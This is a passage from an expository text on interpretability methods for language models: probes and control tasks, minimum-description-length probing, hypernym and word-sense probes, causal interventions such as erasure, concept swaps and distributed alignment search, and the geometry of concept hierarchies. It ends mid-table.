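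These counts assume that the points are in general position, meaning roughly that no more of them than necessary lie in a common flat subspace. Real data often violate this. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, show that the capacity then depends on the dimensions that the data span. If the 300 vectors lay in a flat subspace of 50 dimensions, the capacity would be 102 points, and a linear probe could fit almost none of the possible labellings. The experimenter rarely knows in advance how close a model's vectors come to lying in such a subspace, but can measure how easily a probe memorises them.

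### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. In our example, "owl" might become a vehicle and "truck" a food. The random labels are about as frequent as the real ones, but a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

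Hewitt and Liang tested probes for 45 parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the large one predicts meaningless labels nearly as well, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. Penalising large weights or using fewer training examples could also make probes more selective, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not do so reliably.

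Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

Control tasks are less useful when the data is split by concept. Hewitt and Liang note that the control score cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose words were in the training data, plus chance on the rest. Suppose our probe scores 90% on new sentences about training nouns, 85% on the control task for the same sentences, and 55% on new nouns. Its selectivity on the training nouns is only 5 points. It can't have memorised labels for the new nouns, so the control score there falls to chance, about 17%, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The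 experimenter can still use a control task with a split by sentence to choose between probes, but should base claims about the category on the new nouns.

Some papers also object to the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task but has only one label in the control task, so the control ignores context. The same is true for "horse" if the labels are WordNet senses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the control task and so looked unselective, but other tests suggested the opposite. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are irrelevant if a word's identity reveals nothing about its label. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still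 presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

Even with a control task and a split by concept, a probe can still rely on cues in the surrounding text. If the test sentences about animals often contain "fur", a classifier trained on the words alone can do well too, so training one provides a baseline for the probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a user's query requires. On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the probes scored 92.5–94.8%, while the best text-only classifier reached 86.0%. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60.5–62.3% and the best text-only classifier to 38.6%. The vectors did contain information beyond surface wording, but less than the original scores suggested.

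### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has the nouns' vectors and categories, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the categories in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of six equally likely categories takes log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so 300 labels take about 775 bits. With a shared probe, sending a label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

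Bob doesn't have a trained probe, however, so its cost has to count as well. In the online version, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on these labels, use it for the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue in this way. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

where K is the number of categories. Suppose Alice sends 30 labels for 78 bits, and the resulting probe gives the correct category a probability of 80% for each remaining noun. These cost 0.32 bits each, or 87 bits in all, for a total of 165. If the labels are random, the first 30 don't help to predict the rest, and the total stays near 775. Yet a linear probe trained on all 300 nouns could fit both sets of labels perfectly.

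In Voita and Titov's experiment on parts of speech in ELMo, accuracy was sometimes misleading. For the vectors that enter the first layer, their probe scored 93.7% on the real labels and 96.3% on the control task's random labels, but encoding the real labels took 173 kilobits and encoding the random ones took 302. At the first layer, the accuracies differed modestly (97.5% and 91.9%), while the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. A second way of measuring code length, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave 85 and 470 kilobits. The code lengths also changed little across ten probe designs.

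To use this method with a reference set, the experimenter should put new nouns in every block. If sentences about owls appear in several blocks, the probe can label the later ones more easily only because it has memorised the word.

### Probing for hypernyms

A category probe classifies single words, but a hypernym probe has to classify pairs, and a linear classifier on two concatenated vectors can't do this properly. Its score for the pair (x, y) is a · x + b · y + c, so it scores each word separately. Take the correct pairs owl–bird and pine–tree and the wrong pairs owl–tree and pine–bird. The scores of the correct pairs add up to the same total as those of the wrong pairs, so the classifier can't accept both correct pairs and reject both wrong ones. A relation probe therefore needs a hidden layer, products of the two vectors, or a bilinear score xᵀWy, which multiplies every unit of one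 vector with every unit of the other. All of these make the probe more flexible and usually better at memorising.

Ravichander and colleagues studied hypernyms in BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They began without a probe, building on an earlier test in which BERT completed sentences like "A robin is a ___" for 18 nouns. BERT had ranked the correct one of nine categories first every time. They used WordNet to extend the list to 576 nouns and added plural versions, such as "Robins are ___". BERT was right on 67.5% of the singular sentences and 44.1% of the plural ones, but it got both versions right for only 36.6% of the nouns. For example, it ranked "vehicle" first for "A car is a ___" but "trees" first for "Cars are ___".

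This is a failure of systematicity in roughly Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, since both sentences require the same knowledge. Ravichander and colleagues suspect that BERT had partly memorised phrases. For pairs that occur on Wikipedia in the form "[noun] is a [category]", it was right 78.3% of the time. However, this result is about BERT's answers, and vectors can contain information that a model doesn't use in a particular sentence.

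In their second experiment, they trained a probe with a hidden layer on pairs of word vectors. The wrong pairs were hard because the false hypernym came from the same broad group as the true one. The probe scored 92.8% when the specific nouns were new but the hypernyms had appeared in training, and 58.5% when both were new, with chance at 50%. Older word vectors that ignore context scored 58.2% on the harder test, so BERT had no clear advantage.

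The first score is evidence of categories, because a probe can reach it by learning to recognize birds, tools and trees separately. The second score tests for a general relation, but the true hypernyms came from only nine categories, so the probe had few examples from which to learn one. The low second score is therefore weaker evidence against a general relation than the high first score is for categories.

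In a larger study, *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) compared nine model types, from word2vec, which has one vector per word, to BERT and GPT-2. They divided WordNet's synsets 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, with no synset or word in more than one set. They added an unrelated third concept to each hypernym pair and used a probe with 384 hidden units to predict whether one concept was above another in the hierarchy. With all layers joined together, F1, a score that combines missed pairs and false alarms, ranged from 0.77 for word2vec to 0.84 for a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. When random vectors replaced the models' vectors, the probe was right about 50% of the time, as expected for words it had not seen in training.

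These scores come from an easier task than Ravichander and colleagues' test. Three concepts form six ordered pairs: one correct pair, the same pair reversed, and four that include the unrelated concept. A probe can reject those four by detecting that the concepts are barely related. Word2vec also scores close to the best model, which suggests that much of the score depends on information available without context.

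Aspillaga and colleagues also rebuilt a 46-concept part of WordNet from the probe's answers. BERT's version was the closest to the original, with the broad categories in place but many of the finer links wrong. The linear methods they tried did not recover the structure, so they concluded that the models do not encode it linearly. That conclusion is too strong, because a different linear method might succeed. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Limisiewicz and Mareček. In that study, a linear probe predicted depth and distance in WordNet from about 20 dimensions of BERT's vectors, but only for words in the same sentence.

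Cao and colleagues also object to training on direct and indirect hypernyms together, as Aspillaga and colleagues did. If the training data includes owl–bird, bird–animal and owl–animal, the probe can learn transitivity from those examples, so its success on indirect pairs isn't evidence that the rule comes from the model's vectors. Splitting by pair is even riskier. Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, trained a probe to identify which of two words was the hypernym. They kept the test pairs out of training, but words from those pairs could still appear in it. They balanced the data by including each pair in both orders. The probe scored 0.92 on word2vec vectors, where chance is 0.5, but it could still have learned from other pairs that "direction" is usually the more general word.

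Experimenters can avoid training a probe by comparing distances between vectors directly. *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties* (Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) did this with WordNet concepts and their definitions. BERT placed a concept closer to its parent than to its grandparent in 75.8% of cases, but closer to its parent than to a sibling in only 37.9%, where random distances gave about 50%. This method can't memorise labels, but the distances depend on everything in the vectors. The vectors for owls and hawks may be close because texts describe the two birds similarly, even if a smaller part of the vectors encodes the hierarchy.

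### Probing for DOLCE categories

Jullien and colleagues tested more abstract categories, using the six DOLCE labels described above. They trained 50 probes of varying complexity for each model and reported the one with the highest selectivity:

| Model | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 44% | 25 | 54% | 27 |
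| BERT large | 39% | 22 | 47% | 22 |
| RoBERTa base | 37% | 16 | 53% | 28 |
| RoBERTa large | 40% | 20 | 57% | 30 |

Guessing would give 17%, so the vectors contain some information about the categories, but a simple probe recovers only part of it. That information may not come from the labelled word itself, because Jullien and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in the word and its example sentence. For "ventricle", the probe could have relied on "heart" in the example sentence. In a second task, where the probe had to decide whether a given label was correct, linear probes scored only 50–63%, with chance at 50%.

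The study's best-known figure, about 90% accuracy, comes from fine-tuning, which changes the language model's weights. This shows that BERT and RoBERTa can learn the categories from labelled examples, but it doesn't show that they had already learned them. For example, a linear probe scored 18%, practically chance, on vectors from a version of RoBERTa large previously trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning on the DOLCE labels, the same model reached 89%.

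### Word senses in two dictionaries

Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, used an even simpler classifier. For each sense of a word, they averaged the vectors from its training sentences. They then gave each test sentence whichever of its word's senses had the closest average. They ran this on BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, which all read text in both directions. One set of sentences came from the SemCor corpus, labelled with WordNet senses, and the other came from the Oxford Dictionary of English.

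DeBERTa-v3 did best, with an F1 of 90.5% on the Oxford senses and 71.1% on the WordNet senses, both at the seventh of its twelve layers. At the last layer, its scores fell to 75.9% and 55.2%, so testing only that layer would have badly underestimated the model. BERT and RoBERTa peaked around the tenth and eleventh layers.

The gap between the dictionaries may mean that the model's senses match Oxford's better than WordNet's. Teglia and colleagues looked for other causes. Although WordNet is known for overly fine distinctions, the words in the two sets had almost the same number of senses on average, 2.82 for WordNet and 2.93 for Oxford. Rare senses didn't explain the gap either, since it remained when every sense had exactly five examples, with scores of 70.8% for WordNet and 88.1% for Oxford.

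The example sentences did differ. At the seventh layer, the average similarity between Oxford sentences was 69 for the same sense of a word and 18 for different senses. For SemCor, the figures were 61 and 48. Teglia and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the dictionary examples, which may be less varied than ordinary text. A comparison of two reference sets should therefore use similar sentences for both, or differences between the sentences will affect the result. The test also covers only senses that the classifier has seen in training, so it cannot show whether a category extends to new words.

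### Probes on newer models

The 2026 studies also examine relations between words, left-to-right models, and the course of training. Cao and colleagues tested six relations with more than 6.8 million examples. Words in one-way relations to a target, such as its hypernyms, occupied a fairly distinct region of the vector space, more distinct than that of its synonyms or antonyms. But even for one-way relations, the vectors reflected the logical properties only moderately well. The word itself tended to matter more in left-to-right models, while its context tended to matter more in models that fill in blanks.

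*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from a linear probe for the 1,000 most frequent word senses in SemCor on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy dropped in the middle layers and partly recovered in the later ones. DeBERTa-v3 showed almost the reverse pattern, so the best layer for one model does not reliably predict the best layer for another.

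Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 stages of training. The 12 tasks included supersenses, which are broad WordNet categories such as "animal" and "food". The researchers measured probe selectivity and how strongly the model's prediction error depended on the directions the probe had found. From this dependence, they subtracted the same measure for a control task. The resulting value reached its first peak before selectivity rose fastest in 11 of the 12 tasks for the smaller model and 9 for the larger. For supersenses in Pythia-1B, it then declined but stayed positive. Selectivity and dependence can therefore change separately, so a probe score can't replace an intervention.

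Pythia, Gemma and the models in *Structured but Silent* are all far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. The procedure works for any model whose activation vectors are available, but the scores may differ in larger models.

### What a probe can decide

Probes are most useful for telling local from distributed concepts. If a probe on all units scores 96% on new nouns and the best single unit scores 95%, one unit is enough to read the category. If the single unit scored only 60%, the information would be spread across units. Selecting the unit requires words that are not in the test set, because the best of 4,096 random units will score well above chance on the words used to select it.

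A probe's weights don't reliably show whether a concept is local or distributed, because they also depend on the penalty used in training. If two units carry the same signal, a penalty on squared weights divides the weight equally between them, which makes the concept look distributed. A penalty on absolute weights can leave all the weight on one unit, which makes the same concept look local.

A probe is less suited to telling discrete from graded concepts. Its training labels are yes or no, and the sigmoid pushes its outputs toward 0 and 1. Even before the sigmoid, the scores for training words can take just two values. With 300 nouns in general position and 4,096 units, some set of weights gives every noun labeled "animal" a score of exactly 1 and every other noun exactly −1, even if the labels are random. Only words outside the training set are therefore informative, and they should preferably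 include borderline cases and have human ratings. If robins score higher than penguins and penguins higher than bats, as people's ratings of "bird" would suggest, the direction is probably graded. The experimenter still has to rule out that the scores just follow word frequency.

Category probes can't show whether concepts combine by rule, because they don't test combinations. A probe that reads the subject of a sentence can help if the test sentences contain new pairings of names, but the result depends on the type of probe. In the original two-unit code for Ann and Bill, a linear probe can read both subject and object. After the swap that turned the code into a lookup table, "Ann sees Ann" is (0, 2), "Ann sees Bill" is (2, 0), "Bill sees Ann" is (0, −2) and "Bill sees Bill" is (−2, 0). The sum of the units still gives the subject, so a linear probe for subjects still works and doesn't reveal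 the change. A linear probe for objects fails because no straight line separates the two sentences with Ann as object from the two with Bill. A probe with a hidden layer can still recover the object by checking which unit is further from zero, so its success doesn't reveal that the rule has been lost.

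## Checking that the model uses what the probe finds

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the activation vectors contain some information, not that the model uses it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a language model has an added unit whose value is −1 after a masculine subject and +1 after a feminine one, but which connects to nothing in the later layers. A probe can read the subject's gender from this unit perfectly, but the unit has no effect on the model's predictions.

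Ordinary models can also contain information they don't use. The vector for "owl" has to distinguish owls from thousands of other things, so a probe can compute facts from it that the model never computes. The model may also use information for some predictions but not for the one under study. In geometric terms, later layers may respond to only some directions in the activation space. Changes at right angles to all of those directions then don't affect the output, even if a probe can easily detect them.

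Interventions directly test whether the model uses what the probe finds. They edit an activation vector and check whether the output matches a prediction. The edit can erase a concept, replace it with another, or copy in part of the vector from a different input.

### Erasing a concept

To erase "animal", the experimenter trains a probe for it, scales the probe's weights to a vector u of length 1, and subtracts from each activation vector h the part that lies along u:

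h′ = h − (h · u) u

If h is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then h · u is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). The reading along u is now 0 for every word, so this probe can no longer separate animals from tools. If the model relies on the direction to complete "An owl is a kind of", it should do worse on such sentences but not on unrelated tasks, such as forming the past tense of verbs. As a control, the experimenter erases the same number of random directions.

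Sutter and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Earlier results in their study had suggested that two directions at one layer recorded whether to carry a one. Erasing both lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model does not rely on the two directions when it adds.

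If a model still performs a task after something is deleted, that does not quite prove the model was not using it, because models can have backups. Boleda describes a study by Wang and colleagues, who switched off some of the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to predict the indirect object of a sentence. The prediction still worked to some extent, because other heads took over. Similarly, the classifier in Lovering and Pavlick's image networks could still use the layout after the deletion, even though the probe could no longer detect it.

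A large drop in accuracy is ambiguous too, because directions overlap. In the example of superposition, the three concepts' directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Erasing the first also lowers the second concept's reading along its own direction, from 1 to 0.75. The model may then do worse because the edit damaged a concept the experimenter didn't mean to change.

### Swapping one concept for another

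Replacing a concept allows a more specific prediction. Random damage might stop a model from completing "Paris is part of" with "France", but it would rarely produce "Germany". Sakata and colleagues tried to produce exactly this kind of change. They edited the vector of the item's last token at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖ (v_new − v_old)

Here v_old and v_new are directions for "part of France" and "part of Germany", ‖h‖ is the length of h, and β sets the strength of the edit. The edit succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, this kind of edit changed Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer, but failed to change LeBron James's from basketball to tennis.

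The weights of a probe could serve as the directions, but Sakata and colleagues derived them from the model's own computation. For each step up each hierarchy, such as from country to region, they estimated a separate linear map

R(s) = W s + b

from the vector s of the lower concept at one layer to the vector of its parent at a later layer. The matrix W records how much each unit of the parent's vector changes when a unit of s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. They then ran the map backwards, from the parent's vector to a direction among the lower concepts, using only the strongest directions of W. In Llama 3.1 8B, this meant mapping layer 12 to layer 21 and keeping 160 of 4,096 dimensions. They call the resulting collection of directions linear hierarchical encoding.

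The map describes a relation, not a list of labels, so it can produce a direction for "part of Japan" without any Asian examples. This made it possible to hold out whole branches for testing.

Sakata and colleagues computed two scores on the test branches. For accuracy, they multiplied an item's vector with the direction of each possible parent and checked whether the correct parent had the highest result. Causality is the share of swaps that succeeded. They tested places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms on four models. Each cell gives accuracy first and causality second:

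| Hierarchy | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

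These scores cover only items that all four models answered correctly in the multiple-choice test. Sakata and colleagues also chose the layers and the number of dimensions that gave the best average of the two scores, which may inflate both.

On organisms, Qwen3 14B has a probe accuracy of 0.80 and a causality of 0.12. Its accuracy is close to Qwen3 8B's and slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B's, but swaps along the same directions succeeded about three times as often in Qwen3 8B and more than four times as often in Llama 3.1 8B. Probe accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

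Additional results from Sakata and colleagues show that linear edits can change Qwen3 14B's answers quite often, which makes doubtful their suggestion that the representations behind its word predictions may not be linear. The scores in the table come from a prompt that lists several possible parents and asks the model to pick one. With a plain prompt such as "a panther is a", accuracy on organisms was again 0.80, but causality rose from 0.12 to 0.47. For people, causality rose from 0.28 to 0.78 (the 0.28 differs from the table because it includes items that the other models got wrong). Using the average vector of all items under a parent, an even simpler kind of direction, gave a causality of 0.54 on organisms. Much of the original gap between accuracy and causality therefore came from the prompt.

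A failed swap is generally weaker evidence than a successful one, because the edit may have been too small, at the wrong token or along a slightly wrong direction. The method used to find the direction matters. For organisations in Llama 3.1 8B, directions from a standard linear classifier had an accuracy of 0.72 and a causality of 0.35, while those from linear hierarchical encoding had 0.93 and 0.57.

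When Sakata and colleagues estimated a map on one hierarchy and tested it on another, accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of hierarchies, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs the swaps almost never worked. Llama 3.1 8B thus seems to have some cues to hierarchy shared by people, places and organisms, but the directions that change its answers are mostly specific to one domain.

Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the hierarchies have similar shapes. They treated the directions for each hierarchy as a cloud of points, grew a ball around every point, and recorded when clusters merged and loops formed. The average distance between two hierarchies' records was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this difference may come from processing, because the hierarchies' directions had gone through the linear map and been scaled to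 length 1, while the vectors for the ordinary nouns came straight from the model.

### Neurons and attention heads for grammar

If a concept is local, editing a single unit, or neuron, should be enough to change it. The clearest examples come from grammar. Boleda describes a 2019 study in which Bau and colleagues edited single neurons in a translation model. The model had translated "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" into French with a past-tense verb, "a appuyé". After they changed the value of one neuron, it used the present tense, "appuie".

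Another neuron controlled gender. The model first translated "the interested parties" into Spanish as "las partes interesadas", which is feminine. After the edit it produced "los partidos interesados", with a masculine article, noun and adjective. The edit also changed the meaning, because "parte" is always feminine and the masculine noun that replaced it, "partidos", refers to political parties. Editing one neuron can therefore affect more than the intended grammatical property, so the experimenter should check what else changed.

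Boleda reviews similar evidence from language models. Ferrando and colleagues found small sets of neurons that help GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models make grammatical predictions, including subject-verb agreement. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Gemma 2B uses the same circuit, a small network of components, for this agreement in English and Spanish. That suggests a fairly abstract mechanism, because the verb forms differ between the two languages.

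Other findings in the review are weaker because they are only correlations. One neuron in RoBERTa responds to verbs in the simple past. One attention head in BERT links possessives to their nouns, such as "its" to "plant" in "its giant Renton, Wash., plant". Without an intervention, these findings, like a successful probe, don't show that the model uses the information.

The intervention results support Boleda's claim that some grammar is near-symbolic in her sense. They do not show that tense is discrete, because the verb could change tense even if the neuron's effect were gradual. An experimenter could test for discreteness by changing the neuron's activation in small steps and plotting the probability of each tense, and could test for a rule by making the same edit with many verbs and sentence types.

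There is less evidence for a contrast between grammar and word meaning. Even within grammar, Bau and colleagues found that gender and number were more distributed than tense. Research on syntax in language models is also narrow. Boleda and her collaborators reviewed 337 articles and found that 69% covered only English and 30% of the results concerned BERT. A fair comparison of grammar and word meaning would run the same search, with the same edits, on WordNet categories in the same model.

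### Exchanging part of a vector between two inputs

The previous methods need a direction before the edit. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, instead learns which part of the vector to edit. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, start from an algorithm that the model might implement, with at least one intermediate variable. Suppose the algorithm first finds a word's category and then uses it to complete "An owl is a kind of". If the category is copied from "truck", the algorithm's answer changes to "vehicle". DAS looks for a part of the activation vector that has the same effect in the model:

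1. Run the model on a base input ("owl") and a source input ("truck").
2. Rotate both activation vectors with a matrix R.
3. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers run.
5. Adjust R, but not the model, until the outputs match the algorithm's for as many pairs of inputs as possible.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matching outputs. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the model as in the algorithm.

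Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for the rotation with a network that computes "and" for two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false. Its two units are 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the units are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28), respectively. Copying the first input from the source should change the answer to "true", but copying the first unit gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum of 1.54 is too low. Rotating both vectors by 20 degrees recovers the original inputs. Copying the first number then gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the network answers "true". The network stores each input separately, along a direction that combines both units.

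If k is the length of the whole vector, the swap replaces everything about the owl with the truck, and a change of answer shows nothing about categories. In the original method the experimenter sets k by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it. The numbers outside the exchanged part form a leftover subspace, which holds activity irrelevant to the algorithm (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025).

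Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take four objects and decide whether the first two and the last two were both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. DAS found a part of the vector for each of the two comparisons, with a score of 100%, while the best match using groups of whole neurons scored 73%. They then searched the part for the first comparison for a smaller part that identified the first object, and scored 51%, about chance. The network seems to have computed whether the objects were equal, as a symbolic algorithm would, without keeping the objects themselves in that part of the vector.

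Their second experiment is closer to work with WordNet. They trained BERT further on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and its hypernym "car", until it could always tell whether the first sentence implied the second. DAS again scored 100%, this time for a variable that recorded whether one word implies the other. But when they split this part of the vector further, treating it as a record of the two individual words scored 97–98%, so what looked like an is-a relation was the identities of the two words stored side by side. An experimenter who finds a hypernym variable should therefore check whether the two words alone explain it. Both experiments' scores come from the pairs used to learn the rotation, so they don't show how well the result carries over to new words.

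### If the map can be anything

DAS uses rotations, but the definition behind it permits any invertible map between activation vectors and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a few fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, so the test cannot show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always have different activation vectors and that, for each possible output, every layer has some vector that leads to it. The map can then act as a lookup table. It identifies the two inputs from their vectors, finds the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and supplies a vector that produces this answer.

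Sutter and colleagues built such maps using sentences like "Ann and Bill found a mango. Bill gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Ann". With a flexible non-linear map, they matched an algorithm for this task to untrained Pythia models with random weights, and scored 100%. They also matched it to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

Philosophers raised a similar objection decades ago. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes early accounts that said a physical system implements a computation if some mapping connects their states. A series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this was too permissive and that an account of computation has to limit which mappings count.

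For language models, the usual response is to restrict the map in advance, typically to rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this advisable if there is independent reason to think that the model stores the concept linearly. Their results give the restriction some support. As the largest Pythia model in their tests learned the task, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance, whereas the most flexible map scored near 100% from the start. But they acknowledge that they can't formally justify preferring the linear result. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and the restriction will hide any concept that the model stores non-linearly.

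Testing on new words is a further safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed on the new ones. Splitting the data by concept, which stops a probe from memorising, therefore also helps to expose a map that works as a lookup table.

Linear maps can still produce false positives. In the 2026 study, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia-1B for an absurd rule, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The model doesn't follow this rule, but swaps made with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced results that fit it. The swaps combined two unrelated directions, one that separates the subjects by gender and one that affects the verb.

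For example, suppose the first number in a vector is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the model uses a plural verb if the second number is positive. Both words are singular, so their vectors are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). If we replace only the part of the "man" vector along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "woman", we add (3, 3) and get (0, 2), so the verb becomes plural. The words' difference in gender has changed the second number, which has nothing to do with gender.

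The same problem arose with a hypothesis more plausible than the rule about gender. Researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B might carry a one when adding. Swaps along the directions for carrying changed the sum by 10, as predicted, but erasing those directions barely affected addition. Sutter and colleagues could also train the map to change the sum by other amounts, which a real carrying mechanism would not do.

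They detected such cases by moving vectors to many points in the plane of the two directions and recording the output at each. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false rules, one diagonal of the plane separates the inputs and the other separates the outputs. An experimenter using WordNet categories can add a nonsense rule, such as one in which animals take singular verbs and tools take plural ones, and learn a map for it in the same way. If swaps follow the nonsense rule about as often as the real one, success with the real rule is weak evidence that the model uses the category.

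## Testing whether a concept hierarchy appears in the geometry

Probes and swaps test one category or one is-a link at a time. A hierarchy like WordNet also suggests how the vectors for different concepts should be arranged. The vector for "bird", for example, might be the vector for "animal" plus a part that separates birds from other animals. Park and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about angles and tested it on the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B.

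### Choosing how to measure angles

A model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles between its vectors. In the earlier example with two tokens, the activation vector (2, 1) gave "meows", with (1, 1), a score of 3 and "barks", with (1, −1), a score of 1. Suppose we double the first unit of every unembedding vector and halve the first unit of every activation vector. The activation vector is now (1, 1), "meows" is (2, 1) and "barks" is (2, −1), so the scores are still 3 and 1. But the two tokens' vectors used to be at right angles, with a cosine of 0, and now they have a cosine of 0.6. (The cosine is the dot product divided by both lengths, and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way.)

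To interpret angles, an experimenter therefore has to add a requirement. Park and colleagues require right angles between concepts that are causally separable, meaning that the output can take any combination of their values. Sex and language are causally separable, for example, because a model can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to the French "roi" without changing the sex. A causal inner product is a way of computing dot products that meets this requirement.

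They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together across the vocabulary. The formula subtracts the average vector from each vocabulary vector and rescales the results so that they spread equally in every direction. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes the purpose as isolating causally separable concepts and limiting side effects. Activation vectors get the inverse rescaling, which keeps the model's predictions the same.

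Whitening has two limitations. It mixes the model's original units, so results in the whitened space can't show whether a concept is local or distributed. It also uses the unembedding vectors, so it applies only to the end of the network. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open problem.

### From a direction to a vector

Adding a vector ℓ to the activation vector changes the score of token y by ℓ · g(y). If ℓ stands for "animal", adding it should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "cat" and "dog". This requires all animal tokens to have the same dot product with ℓ. By the same argument, all other tokens must share a second value, which becomes 0 with a suitable choice of origin. The gap between the two values then gives ℓ a natural length as well as a direction.

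An exact vector of this kind would make "animal" discrete in the same sense as it is in WordNet, since "cat" would be exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate vectors, with some scatter around both values but little enough to keep animals separate from everything else.

A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, forms a polytope, a shape whose corners are the vectors of these values. With four values it is usually a tetrahedron. If the model can give the values any combination of probabilities, the polytope must be a simplex, the general name for triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

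The main theorem concerns the difference between a child concept and its parent. Suppose the concept vectors are (2, 0, 0) for "animal", (2, 1, 0) for "bird" and (2, 0, 1) for "fish", and the tokens have the following vectors:

| Token | Change from adding "animal" | Change from adding "bird" | Change from adding "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
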